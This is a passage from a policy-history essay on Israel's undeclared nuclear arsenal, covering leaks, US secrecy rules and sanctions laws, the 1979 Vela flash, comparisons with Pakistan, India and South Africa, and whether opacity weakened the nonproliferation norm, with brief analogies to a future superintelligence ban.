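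Insiders who talk risk prosecution, even decades later. Yitzhak Ya'akov was the army's liaison to the nuclear project when Israel assembled its first devices, just before the Six-Day War. In 1999 he told Cohen about a contingency plan he had drawn up in May 1967, codenamed Shimshon, to fly a device by helicopter to the eastern Sinai and explode it as a demonstration if Israel faced destruction. He also told his story to an Israeli journalist. The authorities arrested him in 2001, when he was in his seventies, and a court gave him a suspended sentence for passing on secret information.

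Israel punished Mordechai Vanunu far more severely. Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, had smuggled a camera into the site and taken about 60 photographs, and in 1986 he described its hidden separation plant to The Sunday Times. The newspaper had physicists check his account and concluded that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Before the story appeared, an agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. In 1988 a Jerusalem court convicted him of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the government has barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission.

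The conviction implied that at least some of what Vanunu revealed was true, because invented claims would not have been secrets. But the court sat behind closed doors and kept most of its judgment secret, so no public Israeli document stated which parts were accurate. Cohen writes that a worldwide consensus emerged after the disclosures that Israel had a small but advanced weapons program. But Israel's official position and the conduct of other governments hardly changed. No comparable leak from Dimona has followed in forty years. Vanunu's treatment is a plausible reason, although better vetting could also explain it.

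A nuclear test would be much harder to contain than a leak, because other governments would record it themselves and Israel could not censor or prosecute them. Cohen reports that Israel had not conducted a full-yield test by 1970, when outsiders already accepted that it had a weapons capability. The Shimshon plan suggests that Israeli officers saw a test mainly as a signal to an enemy, to be used only if everything else had failed.

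### What American officials may not say

American officials are under a similar rule. The Energy Department, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has published only a redacted copy of WNP-136, its two-page classification bulletin on what staff may release about a "potential" Israeli nuclear capability. Under the rule behind the bulletin, present and former employees risk discipline, including dismissal, if they publicly acknowledge that Israel has nuclear weapons, according to *Why the U.S. should start telling the whole truth about Israeli nukes*, a 2024 article from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center by William Burr, the former Pentagon official Richard Lawless and the center's Henry Sokolski.

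The rule also covers historical accounts and documents. Lawless wrote a book about his work against proliferation as a CIA officer. The agency's review board cleared it, but the Pentagon then demanded that he delete the references to Israel's program. The Pentagon also blacked out every mention of the program in a 60-year-old memorandum, written before Israel had a weapon. According to Cohen's National Security Archive essay, Washington declassifies nothing that would imply that it knows Israel has nuclear weapons.

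The U.S. government has made exceptions to its silence. It released a 1974 intelligence estimate which confirmed that Israel had nuclear weapons. A 2008 Defense Department study of future security trends placed Israel in a "growing arc of nuclear powers", which the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time was a departure from normal practice. Under American law, such lapses do not necessarily end official secrecy. When the researcher Grant Smith sued for the full text of WNP-136, he argued that Israel's nuclear weapons were no longer a secret, citing the 1974 estimate, statements by a CIA official and a remark by former president Jimmy Carter. In *Smith v. United States of America*, the judge, Chutkan (2019), ruled against him because a disclosure is official only if it comes from the agency that holds the document, and none of these came from the Energy Department.

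Senior officials improvise when asked directly. In June 2026 a Democratic member of Congress asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether Israel had nuclear weapons, and he replied that "most of the world assesses they do", according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Does Israel have nukes?* (2026). His answer attributed the claim to others, as the Israeli phrase "according to foreign reports" does.

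### The presidential letters

The 1969 understanding was unwritten, and for two decades it rested on memory and habit. After the Gulf War of 1991, governments started to discuss ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and Israeli officials began to feel that this was not enough. Entous (2018), in *How Trump and Three Other U.S. Presidents Protected Israel's Worst-Kept Secret*, reports that President Bill Clinton gave them a letter as part of the deal that brought Israel to the Wye River talks with the Palestinians in 1998. In it, Clinton promised that no American arms-control initiative would "detract" from Israel's "deterrent" capabilities. Later versions added that Israel would "defend itself, by itself", meaning that it would not accept American nuclear protection as a substitute for its own weapons. George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump also signed such letters.

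Israeli leaders read the letters as a pledge that Washington would not press Israel to give up its nuclear weapons while it faced threats to its existence. American officials told Entous that the letters were less categorical and only accepted that Israel would not disarm under current conditions in the region. The disagreement resembles the one over "introduce" in 1968, and again neither government seems to have wanted to settle it.

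Outgoing American administrations were bad at telling their successors about the arrangement. When the Israeli ambassador, Ron Dermer, came to the White House in February 2017 to get Trump's signature, the president's aides had never heard of the letters. The previous administration's copies had gone to the archives, so the only copies at hand were the ones the Israelis had brought. Obama's staff had been just as surprised in 2009. Cohen (2018), in *Time for Israel to Drop Nuclear Ambiguity*, calls the signing a regular ritual that follows the first meeting between a new president and the Israeli prime minister.

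Entous relied on unnamed former officials, and nobody has published a letter. Smith asked the National Archives for Clinton's letter, but the agency refused to confirm or deny that it existed, and a court upheld the refusal, according to the Justice Department's summary, *Smith v. NARA* (2019). The letters probably still exist. In July 2010, after a nonproliferation conference alarmed the Israeli government, Obama said publicly that the United States would never ask Israel to take steps that would "undermine their security interests", which is close to what Entous's sources describe.

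The original American motive for silence, Kissinger's worry about a Soviet guarantee to the Arab states, disappeared when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) gives a reason that still applies: if Washington acknowledged the arsenal, Arab states and Iran would demand that Israel give it up. Israel would refuse, and the United States would have to publicly take a side. American officials gain little from the silence in any given year, but whoever ended it would face a few months of diplomatic trouble.

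### What the sanctions laws require

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress began attaching automatic penalties to proliferation. Two of the resulting laws, named for Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, could in principle apply to Israel. Their current texts are in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title and its section on *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*. A third, sponsored by Senator Larry Pressler, applied only to Pakistan.

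| Law | What leads to a cut-off of aid | What the president does | How the president can keep aid flowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | A country has sent or received uranium-enrichment technology since 4 August 1977 without the required safeguards | Determines that this happened | Certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests, and that the country has given reliable assurances that it will not acquire nuclear weapons |
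| Glenn (1977), on transfers | A country has sent or received technology for separating plutonium since the same date | Determines that this happened | Certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger US security |
| Glenn, on detonations | A non-nuclear-weapon state explodes a nuclear device | Determines that this happened and imposes sanctions "forthwith" | Delays for up to 30 days of congressional session, after which a waiver needs a joint resolution of Congress |
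| Pressler (1985) | The president does nothing | Certifies each year that Pakistan has no nuclear device | Makes the certification |

US law does not quite forbid aid to a nuclear-armed Israel, though critics of American policy often say it does. Neither the Symington nor the Glenn amendment makes possession a trigger for cutting off aid. Israel obtained its reactor and separation plant from France well before August 1977, so even a full admission about Dimona would not by itself require a cut-off. An admission would still be risky, because members of Congress and journalists would start asking what equipment Israel had bought since 1977 and from whom, and some of those purchases might fall under the law.

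Aid stops only if the president determines that a trigger has occurred, and the law sets no deadline for the president to consider the question. Smith made this argument in court too, claiming that aid to Israel was illegal because everyone knew about the weapons. The court replied that the law bars aid only to countries the president has made a finding about, that Smith had not shown there was one for Israel, and that he had no standing to compel one.

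Silence is also safer for a president than making a finding and then waiving Symington. The waiver requires the president to certify that the country has given reliable assurances that it "will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons", which a president could hardly do for Israel.

An acknowledged test would remove most of this leeway. The Glenn amendment uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, with its 1967 cut-off, so Israel would still count as a non-nuclear-weapon state if it acknowledged a test, however old its arsenal. The president would have to end arms sales, military financing and most other aid, and forbid American banks to lend to the Israeli government. Israel receives about $3.8 billion a year in American military aid. But even these sanctions apply only "in the event that the President determines" that a test took place, a condition that mattered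 a good deal in 1979.

### The flash of 1979 and the slip of 2006

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light over the ocean far south of Africa. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions, which produce an unusual double flash. The fireball first gives off a flash lasting about a thousandth of a second. The shock wave then hides the fireball behind a shell of hot, opaque air, and a longer flash follows as the shell cools and becomes transparent. Vela satellites had recorded about 40 earlier double flashes, all from nuclear tests.

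The White House asked a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine the signal. The panel reported in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed for the second flash in a way they had not in earlier tests, and American aircraft sent to collect radioactive debris had found none. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked loose fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

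Others in the government disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds consistent with an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of the Cape. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere at about the right time. In 2018 the researchers Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright pointed to radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered that autumn, and argued that the winds could have carried it from the site.

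The evidence for a test now looks stronger than the evidence against. The panel's explanation requires that a rare accident imitated both flashes and that the sounds and the iodine were coincidences. Who was responsible is less certain. Israel is the main suspect, perhaps with South African help, partly because South Africa probably had too little enriched uranium for a device of its own. In February 1980, Carter wrote in his diary, which he published thirty years later, that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had exploded a device in the ocean near southern Africa.

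Carter never made that finding officially. The Glenn amendment, then two years old, covered detonations, so a finding would have obliged him to cut off aid to Israel within months of the peace treaty with Egypt that he had brokered. An explosion in the atmosphere would also have violated the 1963 treaty banning such tests, which Israel had joined. Nobody has shown that Ruina's panel bent its conclusions to suit the president, and the mismatch between the sensors was real. But Carter needed only reasonable doubt, and a detection by a single ageing satellite over an empty ocean left room for it. To force a response from a reluctant government, a triggering event has to be undeniable as well as visible.

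In a German television interview in December 2006, Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert left less doubt about the arsenal when he objected to comparisons between Israel and Iran. He said Israel threatened nobody, whereas Iran threatened to wipe Israel off the map while "aspiring to have nuclear weapons, as America, France, Israel, Russia", as quoted in The Washington Times (2009). In a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Israel's bomb*, the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis judged that Olmert had in effect confirmed the arsenal. Olmert's spokeswoman denied that he had meant this, and he soon repeated the usual formula that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons. Robert Gates, about to become US defense secretary, had listed Israel among Iran's nuclear-armed neighbours at a Senate hearing only days before the interview.

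Neither remark had legal consequences, because no law or treaty attaches any to a slip of the tongue. Other governments could have treated Olmert's words as a declaration, but those that cared had believed in the arsenal for decades and had already adjusted to it. Burr, Lawless and Sokolski conclude that Israel is effectively no longer silent, because in 2023 an Israeli minister and a member of parliament both spoke of using nuclear weapons in Gaza. That seems premature, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu disowned the minister and suspended him from cabinet meetings, and Israel's official position did not change.

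### Washington's fallback

The United States also came to tolerate undeclared nuclear programs in two other friendly countries, South Africa and Pakistan. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) uses declassified documents and interviews to compare American policy towards all three. It finds that in each case Washington tried to stop the country from getting nuclear weapons, and when that failed, turned to deals to prevent the next steps: a test, a public declaration, the conversion of a device into a usable weapon, or the transfer of nuclear materials to others. On this account, Nixon's bargain with Meir was an early instance of a policy rather than a favour to one ally.

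The reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) accepted the sequence but doubted how hard Washington had tried. Julia Macdonald suspected that Washington would have gone further if the countries had been less useful to it, for example by making the Phantom sale depend on Israel's signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hal Brands thought the article might overstate American firmness on Pakistan. He quoted Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, who said of the objection to Pakistan's program that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Leopoldo Nuti wrote that Washington put Cold War strategy ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* likewise takes the deals as evidence that Washington put strategic and commercial interests first.

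The Israeli record supports both sides. Nixon refused to use the aircraft as leverage against the weapons, as the critics would expect. But he asked Meir for restraint on testing and visibility, so he had not simply lost interest. Rabinowitz and Miller are most convincing on what the United States still wanted after it gave up on prevention, and less convincing on whether it had to give up when it did.

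### Pakistan: a president who had to sign

In April 1979 Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment because Pakistan was importing equipment for a uranium-enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Pakistan became the base for American support to the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 Congress allowed President Ronald Reagan to resume aid, starting with a package worth $3.2 billion.

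Pakistan's program continued, and so did the complaints in Congress. In 1985 the administration accepted the Pressler amendment as a compromise to avoid something stricter. The amendment allowed aid to continue only if the president certified in writing each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

This reversed the arrangement that protected Israel. Under Symington and Glenn, aid continues until a president makes an official finding, whereas under Pressler it stopped unless a president made a statement about possession, the subject on which silence was most useful. Anyone drafting sanctions for a future ban on superintelligence would face the same choice between penalties that wait for an official finding and penalties that apply until someone certifies that the suspect is complying.

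Reagan and George H. W. Bush made the certification every year until 1989, though it became steadily harder to believe. In 1987 Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, told *Time* magazine that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished. Both administrations kept certifying by reading the law narrowly. In his last certification, Bush noted that the test was whether Pakistan possessed a device, not whether it was trying to develop one or had acquired the means to. Under that reading, a country could pass even if it had all the parts of a bomb, as long as it had not assembled them.

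Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in 1990 American intelligence concluded that Pakistan had made the cores for nuclear weapons. That October Bush did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Pakistan lost more than half a billion dollars a year in aid, and 28 F-16 fighters that it had already paid for stayed in the United States. Better intelligence and the Soviet withdrawal both pushed Bush toward this decision, but they came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The annual deadline at least kept him from putting off the decision indefinitely.

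Pakistan kept its own silence for nearly eight years after certification ended. It neither tested nor declared a weapon in that time, although a senior Pakistani diplomat said in 1992 that it had the components for one. After India tested in May 1998, President Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif repeatedly and offered to release the aircraft and seek repeal of the Pressler amendment, but Pakistan carried out its own tests that same month. The United States had already withdrawn most of what it could have threatened to withhold, and Sharif's voters had just seen India explode five devices.

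### India: a test by another name

India exploded a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase had some basis at the time, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing gas. But a peaceful device works the same way as a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not joined, treats them alike. Raja Ramanna, who directed the work, admitted in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

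The name softened the response but did not prevent one. Washington reacted mildly in public and kept supplying fuel to an Indian power station for several years. Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium, ended its nuclear cooperation. The main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, and Congress passed the Symington and Glenn amendments. Sarkar, a reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, observes that the Chinese and Indian tests made American officials fear a chain of new nuclear states, a fear that Israel's undeclared capability never caused.

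India could not return to complete opacity after its first test, but it went 24 years without testing again or declaring an arsenal. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at the test site, and Washington persuaded P. V. Narasimha Rao's government to hold off. The party that took office in March 1998 had campaigned on making India an openly nuclear power. The new government hid its preparations better, tested on 11 and 13 May, and announced that India was a nuclear-weapon state.

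Clinton issued his determination under the Glenn amendment on 13 May, the day of India's second round of tests, as the U.S. Code records. India had announced the explosions itself, so no panel of scientists had to judge whether they had happened. Congress began softening the sanctions in July, when it exempted credits for food exports, which American farmers wanted to protect. The following year it gave the president power to waive most of the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan, and Clinton used that power in October 1999. The law had worked as intended for about seventeen months, but India kept its weapons.

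### South Africa: silence as a bargaining plan

South Africa's white-minority government completed six simple uranium weapons and had started on a seventh. The program's best-known exposure came early, in August 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a test site in the Kalahari desert. Soviet officials told the United States, American satellites confirmed the sighting, and several governments pressed South Africa to stop. The South African government denied planning a test and abandoned the site. Brands, in his review of Rabinowitz and Miller, partly credits American pressure with keeping the program out of public view from then on.

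South Africa's nuclear strategy had three stages. In peacetime the government would leave others uncertain about whether it had the bomb. If a serious military threat developed, it would tell selected Western governments in private that it did. If they did not help, it would declare the weapons or test one. Silence was valuable to South Africa largely because breaking it might frighten the United States into intervening.

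South Africa never got beyond the first stage. By 1989 the wars on its borders were ending, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end the country's isolation. He had the weapons dismantled, brought South Africa into the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and told parliament about them only in March 1993, after inspectors had begun asking how much uranium the country had produced. Knox and Squassoni (2021) describe South Africa as the only country to have dismantled its own nuclear weapons. De Klerk had little to lose by disclosing an arsenal that no longer existed, and doing so helped him persuade inspectors that nothing remained.

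### When silence held and when it broke

The silences that broke did so because of tests or deadlines. No leak ended one, even though Vanunu's was about as complete as a leak can be. India's explosions were undeniable, whereas governments could still dispute whether the Vela flash was a nuclear test. The Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, a statement that intelligence eventually contradicted. Israel has so far avoided both an undeniable test and an annual deadline. Whether it faces such a deadline depends on Congress, where The Jerusalem Post reported growing pressure in 2026 to end the ambiguity.

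Opacity also lasted longest where an outside power had a continuing reason to cooperate and something valuable to withhold. The United States has had both with Israel since 1969. It lost its reason to cooperate with Pakistan when the Soviet army left Afghanistan, and then gave up most of its leverage by cutting off aid. It always had less influence over India, but enough to delay a nuclear test in 1995.

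Rivals also affected whether states kept their silence. Pakistan stayed silent for years after losing American protection but ended its silence within weeks of India's nuclear tests, which seem to have influenced it more than the loss of protection did. None of Israel's rivals in the Middle East has tested a nuclear weapon, so Israel's opacity has never faced the same pressure.

The government that has the weapons must also keep preferring silence. Indian leaders came to value being an acknowledged nuclear power more than the aid they would lose, and de Klerk had more to gain from disclosure once South Africa had dismantled its weapons. Israeli governments have seen little to gain from an announcement, since their enemies already believe the arsenal exists. Four countries are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially as Israel has met all of them at once. Pakistan's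 record after 1990 suggests that a country can keep its arsenal undeclared for at least a few years after its patron stops covering for it.

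## Did the silence weaken or protect the norm against nuclear weapons?

Israel's silence survived leaks, a probable test and a prime minister's slip, but that doesn't show it did other countries any good. The American officials who accepted it in 1969 thought it would, because they expected a public Israeli bomb to push Arab governments towards weapons of their own and to weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had not yet come into force. Critics reply that an exemption everybody knows about has discredited the treaty anyway, and that Washington's refusal to discuss it adds to the damage.

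### How publicity can damage a norm

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that exposing a violation of an international rule often weakens the rule. Most scholars of such rules assume that exposure strengthens them, because it shames the violator and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. The paper describes two ways exposure can have the opposite effect. In what it calls the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that others are breaking the rule, concludes that they care less about the rule than it had thought, and expects breaking it to do less damage to its own reputation. This can happen even when the violator is on the other side of the world. In the threat mechanism, a government learns that a neighbour or enemy is building a bomb and wants one for protection, whatever it thinks of the rule.

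They model the argument as a game with a violator, an enforcer and a bystander. The violator may build a bomb in secret. The enforcer, which in their cases is always the United States, finds out and either publishes or hides the evidence. The bystander sees only what the enforcer publishes, and then decides whether to build a bomb as well. The enforcer does best to publish unless exposure would lead the bystander to build a bomb without making the violator give up.

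The more the bystander already suspects a violation, the less hiding it achieves. In simplified notation, let *m* be the amount by which the bystander prefers obeying the rule to owning a bomb when the violator has none. Let *d* be the extra security that its own bomb would give it if the violator did have one. Once the evidence is public, the bystander builds if *d* is greater than *m*. Without that evidence, it still puts some probability *r* on a hidden violation and builds only if *r* × *d* is greater than *m*. Hiding therefore changes its decision only when *d* lies between *m* and *m*/*r*. If *r* is one third, that range runs from *m* to 3*m*, and hiding restrains many states that would have built a bomb had the evidence been public. The range shrinks as suspicion rises, and when *r* is 90% it ends at about 1.1*m*, so hiding restrains hardly any.

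This model describes concealment and fits opacity badly. In the early 1960s an Arab government might have put the chance of an Israeli bomb at one third. After Vanunu's photographs, that government would have been nearly certain, so the model implies that Washington's silence should have stopped mattering. The model also leaves out pessimism, because Carnegie and Carson assume, for simplicity, that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply.

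Opacity protects the norm only if governments react differently to an announced arsenal than to one they merely believe exists. They plausibly do. An Arab ruler who privately believes in Israel's arsenal can put off responding, and may prefer to. After an announcement, the ruler's own public and generals would want to know what the government intended to do. Carnegie and Carson suggest, only in a footnote, that domestic reactions to a published violation may influence whether a state follows. Kissinger relied on the same idea in 1969 when he wrote that the consequences of an Israeli bomb would begin only once it was public knowledge.

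### What Washington chose to reveal

Carnegie and Carson tested their argument on 13 nuclear programs that were active after the norm took shape, in countries that had not openly declared a weapon. They used declassified documents to establish, for each program, whether American officials expected the country to give way under pressure and whether they expected other countries to follow it.

| | Washington expected the country to give way | Washington did not expect it to |
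|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Publicized: Algeria, Libya | Publicized: Argentina, Brazil |
| **High risk that others would follow** | Publicized: North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990 | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

In the documents on Israel, officials worry about distant countries as well as Israel's neighbours. In February 1969 Henry Owen, who ran policy planning at the State Department, warned that if Israel's capability became known, other countries able to build a bomb "would be less likely to sign the NPT". The New York Times reported the following year that American officials were particularly concerned about India, Japan and Sweden. Owen foresaw that news might keep leaking out until people took the Israeli bomb for granted. According to Carnegie and Carson, the administration hoped to delay other countries'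 weapons by at least five to ten years.

The table offers some evidence that Washington was not simply covering for its friends. The United States hid the programs of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and publicized those of South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection. In South Korea's case, though, publicizing meant that American officials quietly consulted the countries that might supply it and leaked the story to newspapers, without officially criticizing Seoul. India is an odd case of hiding, since it exploded a device in 1974 and announced it, though it called the explosion peaceful.

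The larger limitation is that Carnegie and Carson measured what officials expected rather than what happened. They classify North Korea as likely to give way because American officials once thought it was, but it now has nuclear weapons. The study gives good evidence that American officials kept quiet partly to protect the norm, but the 13 decisions it covers, all by one government, cannot show whether keeping quiet worked.

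### An illustration: ten states and one violator

To illustrate the pessimism mechanism, suppose ten states have agreed not to build some weapon. State 1 will build it after seeing one other state do so, State 2 after seeing two, and so on up to State 10, after seeing ten. A state that never joined the agreement then builds the weapon.

If the outsider announces its weapon, State 1 sees one builder and develops its own. State 2 then sees two builders and does the same, State 3 sees three, and so on until all ten have the weapon. If the outsider admits nothing, the result depends on what the other states count as a builder.

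| What happens | Who follows |
|---|---|
| The outsider announces its weapon | All ten |
| The outsider stays silent, and states count only acknowledged weapons | Nobody |
| The outsider stays silent, but State 1 learns the truth and builds openly | State 1 only |
| The outsider stays silent, but all ten count what they privately believe | All ten |

When State 1 acts on private knowledge, the cascade stops there. The outsider's silence keeps the other states from counting its weapon, so State 2, which needs two acknowledged weapons before it acts, can count only State 1's. If State 1 also kept quiet, there would be two weapons and no public sign that anyone had broken the agreement.

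A CIA study from 1975 described much the same effect. It argued that if new nuclear powers kept their status deliberately vague, countries close to a bomb "would react to the suspicion rather than the demonstrated certainty" of each new arrival. A national intelligence assessment ten years later added that the norm might become "psychologically harder to breach the longer it persists overtly unbroken". Both documents were classified, so neither was written to persuade the public.

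The illustration exaggerates how easily a cascade spreads. It needs a state ready to tip at every step, and if State 4 required five builders instead of four, an open violation would tip only three states. It also counts every weapon equally, although Egypt cared far more about an Israeli bomb than an Indian one. Real states differ in their wealth, technical skill and access to an ally's protection, and heavy punishment of an open violator might make the rest more cautious. Most importantly for the argument about Israel, the illustration keeps the thresholds fixed. A state that discovers the enforcer has been protecting a violator might lose patience with the agreement and lower its own threshold, in which case the silence itself would weaken the agreement.

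### Double standards and the Middle East zone

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that an enforcer that sometimes hides violations cannot credibly promise to report them all, so members may begin to suspect programs that don't exist and arm against them. The closest example is Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington hid what it knew of the Iraqi program during the 1980s, and inspectors discovered how far it had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers, including the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement under which a country accepts stricter inspections. Carnegie and Carson think that alarm over hidden violations may partly explain the change. If so, hiding the violations did harm that members later partly repaired.

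Arab governments have had little trouble finding out about Israel's arsenal, and they complain mainly that the situation is unfair. Every Arab state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, while Israel stayed out and kept its weapons. Iran and Egypt first proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East at the United Nations in 1974, and Arab diplomats have asked for one ever since. In 1990, Egypt widened the proposal to cover chemical and biological weapons.

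The proposal for a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons became part of a bargain in 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. Arab states accepted the extension, and the conference adopted a resolution calling for the zone, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia. In 2010 the members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never took place. Egypt's delegates walked out of a preparatory meeting for the next treaty review in protest. Nuclear Abolition, a campaign site, still lists the unfulfilled 1995 agreement among the treaty's major disputes.

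Israel holds that peace and mutual recognition in the region must come before disarmament. Opacity makes the disagreement harder to negotiate because Israel can hardly discuss the terms for giving up weapons it does not admit to owning. But opacity did not create the disagreement, since Israel would still refuse to give up its arsenal if it announced it tomorrow. Arab diplomats would then also have an official statement to quote against Israel.

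The grievance has weakened the norm somewhat. Egypt refuses to accept the Additional Protocol while Israel remains outside the treaty, so inspectors have weaker rights in the most populous Arab country. But no Arab state has left the treaty over Israel or said it will.

Members review the treaty roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 because of a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops were occupying.

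The 2026 conference also failed, on 22 May, after four weeks of talks among 130 states. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear sites. Iran and several others argued that two nuclear-armed states had attacked the inspected facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Nobody in that argument treated Israel's arsenal as uncertain. Other delegations said the war showed how urgently the region needed the zone. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

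Only the 2015 failure can be traced directly to Israel's weapons, and it had other causes too. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an eyewitness account of the last day in 2026, Elbahtimy recalls that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the latest failure to the Iran war and to the five recognized nuclear powers, which resisted serious talks about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to strip specific commitments from the text. Many governments see a double standard in how the five treat their own promises, and they would see it even if Israel had never built a bomb.

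Avner Cohen, the historian of the Israeli program, objects to opacity on different grounds. He argues that it is outdated, because Israel adopted it when its weapons were new and the Cold War made an announcement dangerous. He also thinks it is undemocratic, because Israelis cannot properly debate their state's most consequential weapons or hold anyone to account for them. Both points seem right, although a policy can be bad for Israeli democracy and still make Egypt or Saudi Arabia less likely to build a bomb. His objection bears on the norm mainly because Israel set an example of a democracy that managed its arsenal with hardly any public scrutiny and suffered little for it abroad.

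### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he could imagine 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. There are nine today. Defenders of the silence can count that as a success, since the norm survived Israel's bomb. But Kennedy was warning of what might happen if governments did nothing, and they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, restricted exports, extended nuclear protection to allies and threatened countries that sought the bomb.

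Israel's silence limited the number of nuclear states only if at least one country refrained from building a bomb because Israel had not announced its own. Such a country needed the ability to build one, a reason to care about Israel in particular, and enough doubt about Israel's arsenal, or enough political room to ignore it, for the lack of an announcement to matter.

West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but had little reason to. Both ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1970s, several years after The New York Times had reported that Washington assumed Israel had the bomb or the parts for one. Both also relied on American nuclear protection, which is a simpler explanation for their restraint. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that a West German chancellor had cited a possible Israeli bomb when considering Germany's nuclear choices, but that is far from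 a decision to build a German weapon.

South Korea's case shows how much an ally's pressure could achieve. When American officials learned of its weapons program in 1975, they threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid and made export loans for its nuclear industry conditional on ratifying the treaty. They also called the American security guarantee into question. South Korea suspended talks on buying a plant to separate plutonium in January 1976 and the whole weapons program that December. Neither Israel's example nor its silence plays a part in this account, and neither explains why Argentina and Brazil stopped short of a bomb. Their growing confidence in each other had more to do with that.

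Egypt is the best candidate for a country that Israel's silence helped keep from building a bomb. President Gamal Abdel Nasser had warned the Arab world about a future Israeli arsenal as early as 1960, and Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981. During those thirteen years Egypt kept open the option of building a bomb and strongly suspected that Israel had one, but it did not build its own. An Israeli announcement might have pushed it to do so. But Egypt was also poor, had fought four wars with Israel by the end of 1973 and could not get the weapons from Moscow. After the peace treaty of 1979, it also had a great deal of American aid to lose. Israel's silence may have made it easier for Egyptian leaders to hold back, but they had other reasons to do so.

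Elsewhere in the region, Iraq and Libya both pursued nuclear weapons despite Israel's silence about its own. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and force probably did more than silence to keep those two countries from getting the bomb. Israel was not the only reason for these programs, since Iraq, for instance, also feared Iran. But the number of attempts weakens the case that silence calmed Israel's neighbours.

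India, Pakistan and North Korea broke the norm openly by testing nuclear weapons, and no other country has joined them. Pakistan followed India in 1998, but it already had the weapons, and its tests only made them public. South Korea and Japan had the most to fear from North Korea and the technical skill to build a bomb, but neither has done so. Both have American protection, so these cases do not prove that open defiance is harmless, but they are evidence against the long chain of imitators in the ten-state illustration.

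The record supports a modest version of the argument that silence protected the norm. In the treaty's first decade, its membership was incomplete and Arab governments could still have some doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons, so an announcement could have done real harm, above all in Egypt. Carnegie and Carson likewise regard young norms as the most fragile, which would apply to any norm against superintelligence. By the 1990s nearly every country had joined the treaty and nearly every government believed the arsenal existed, so the silence was probably preventing much less harm. The damage from double standards is easier to document, but it has consisted of blocked conferences and weaker inspections rather than new nuclear states.

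### The challenge of 2026

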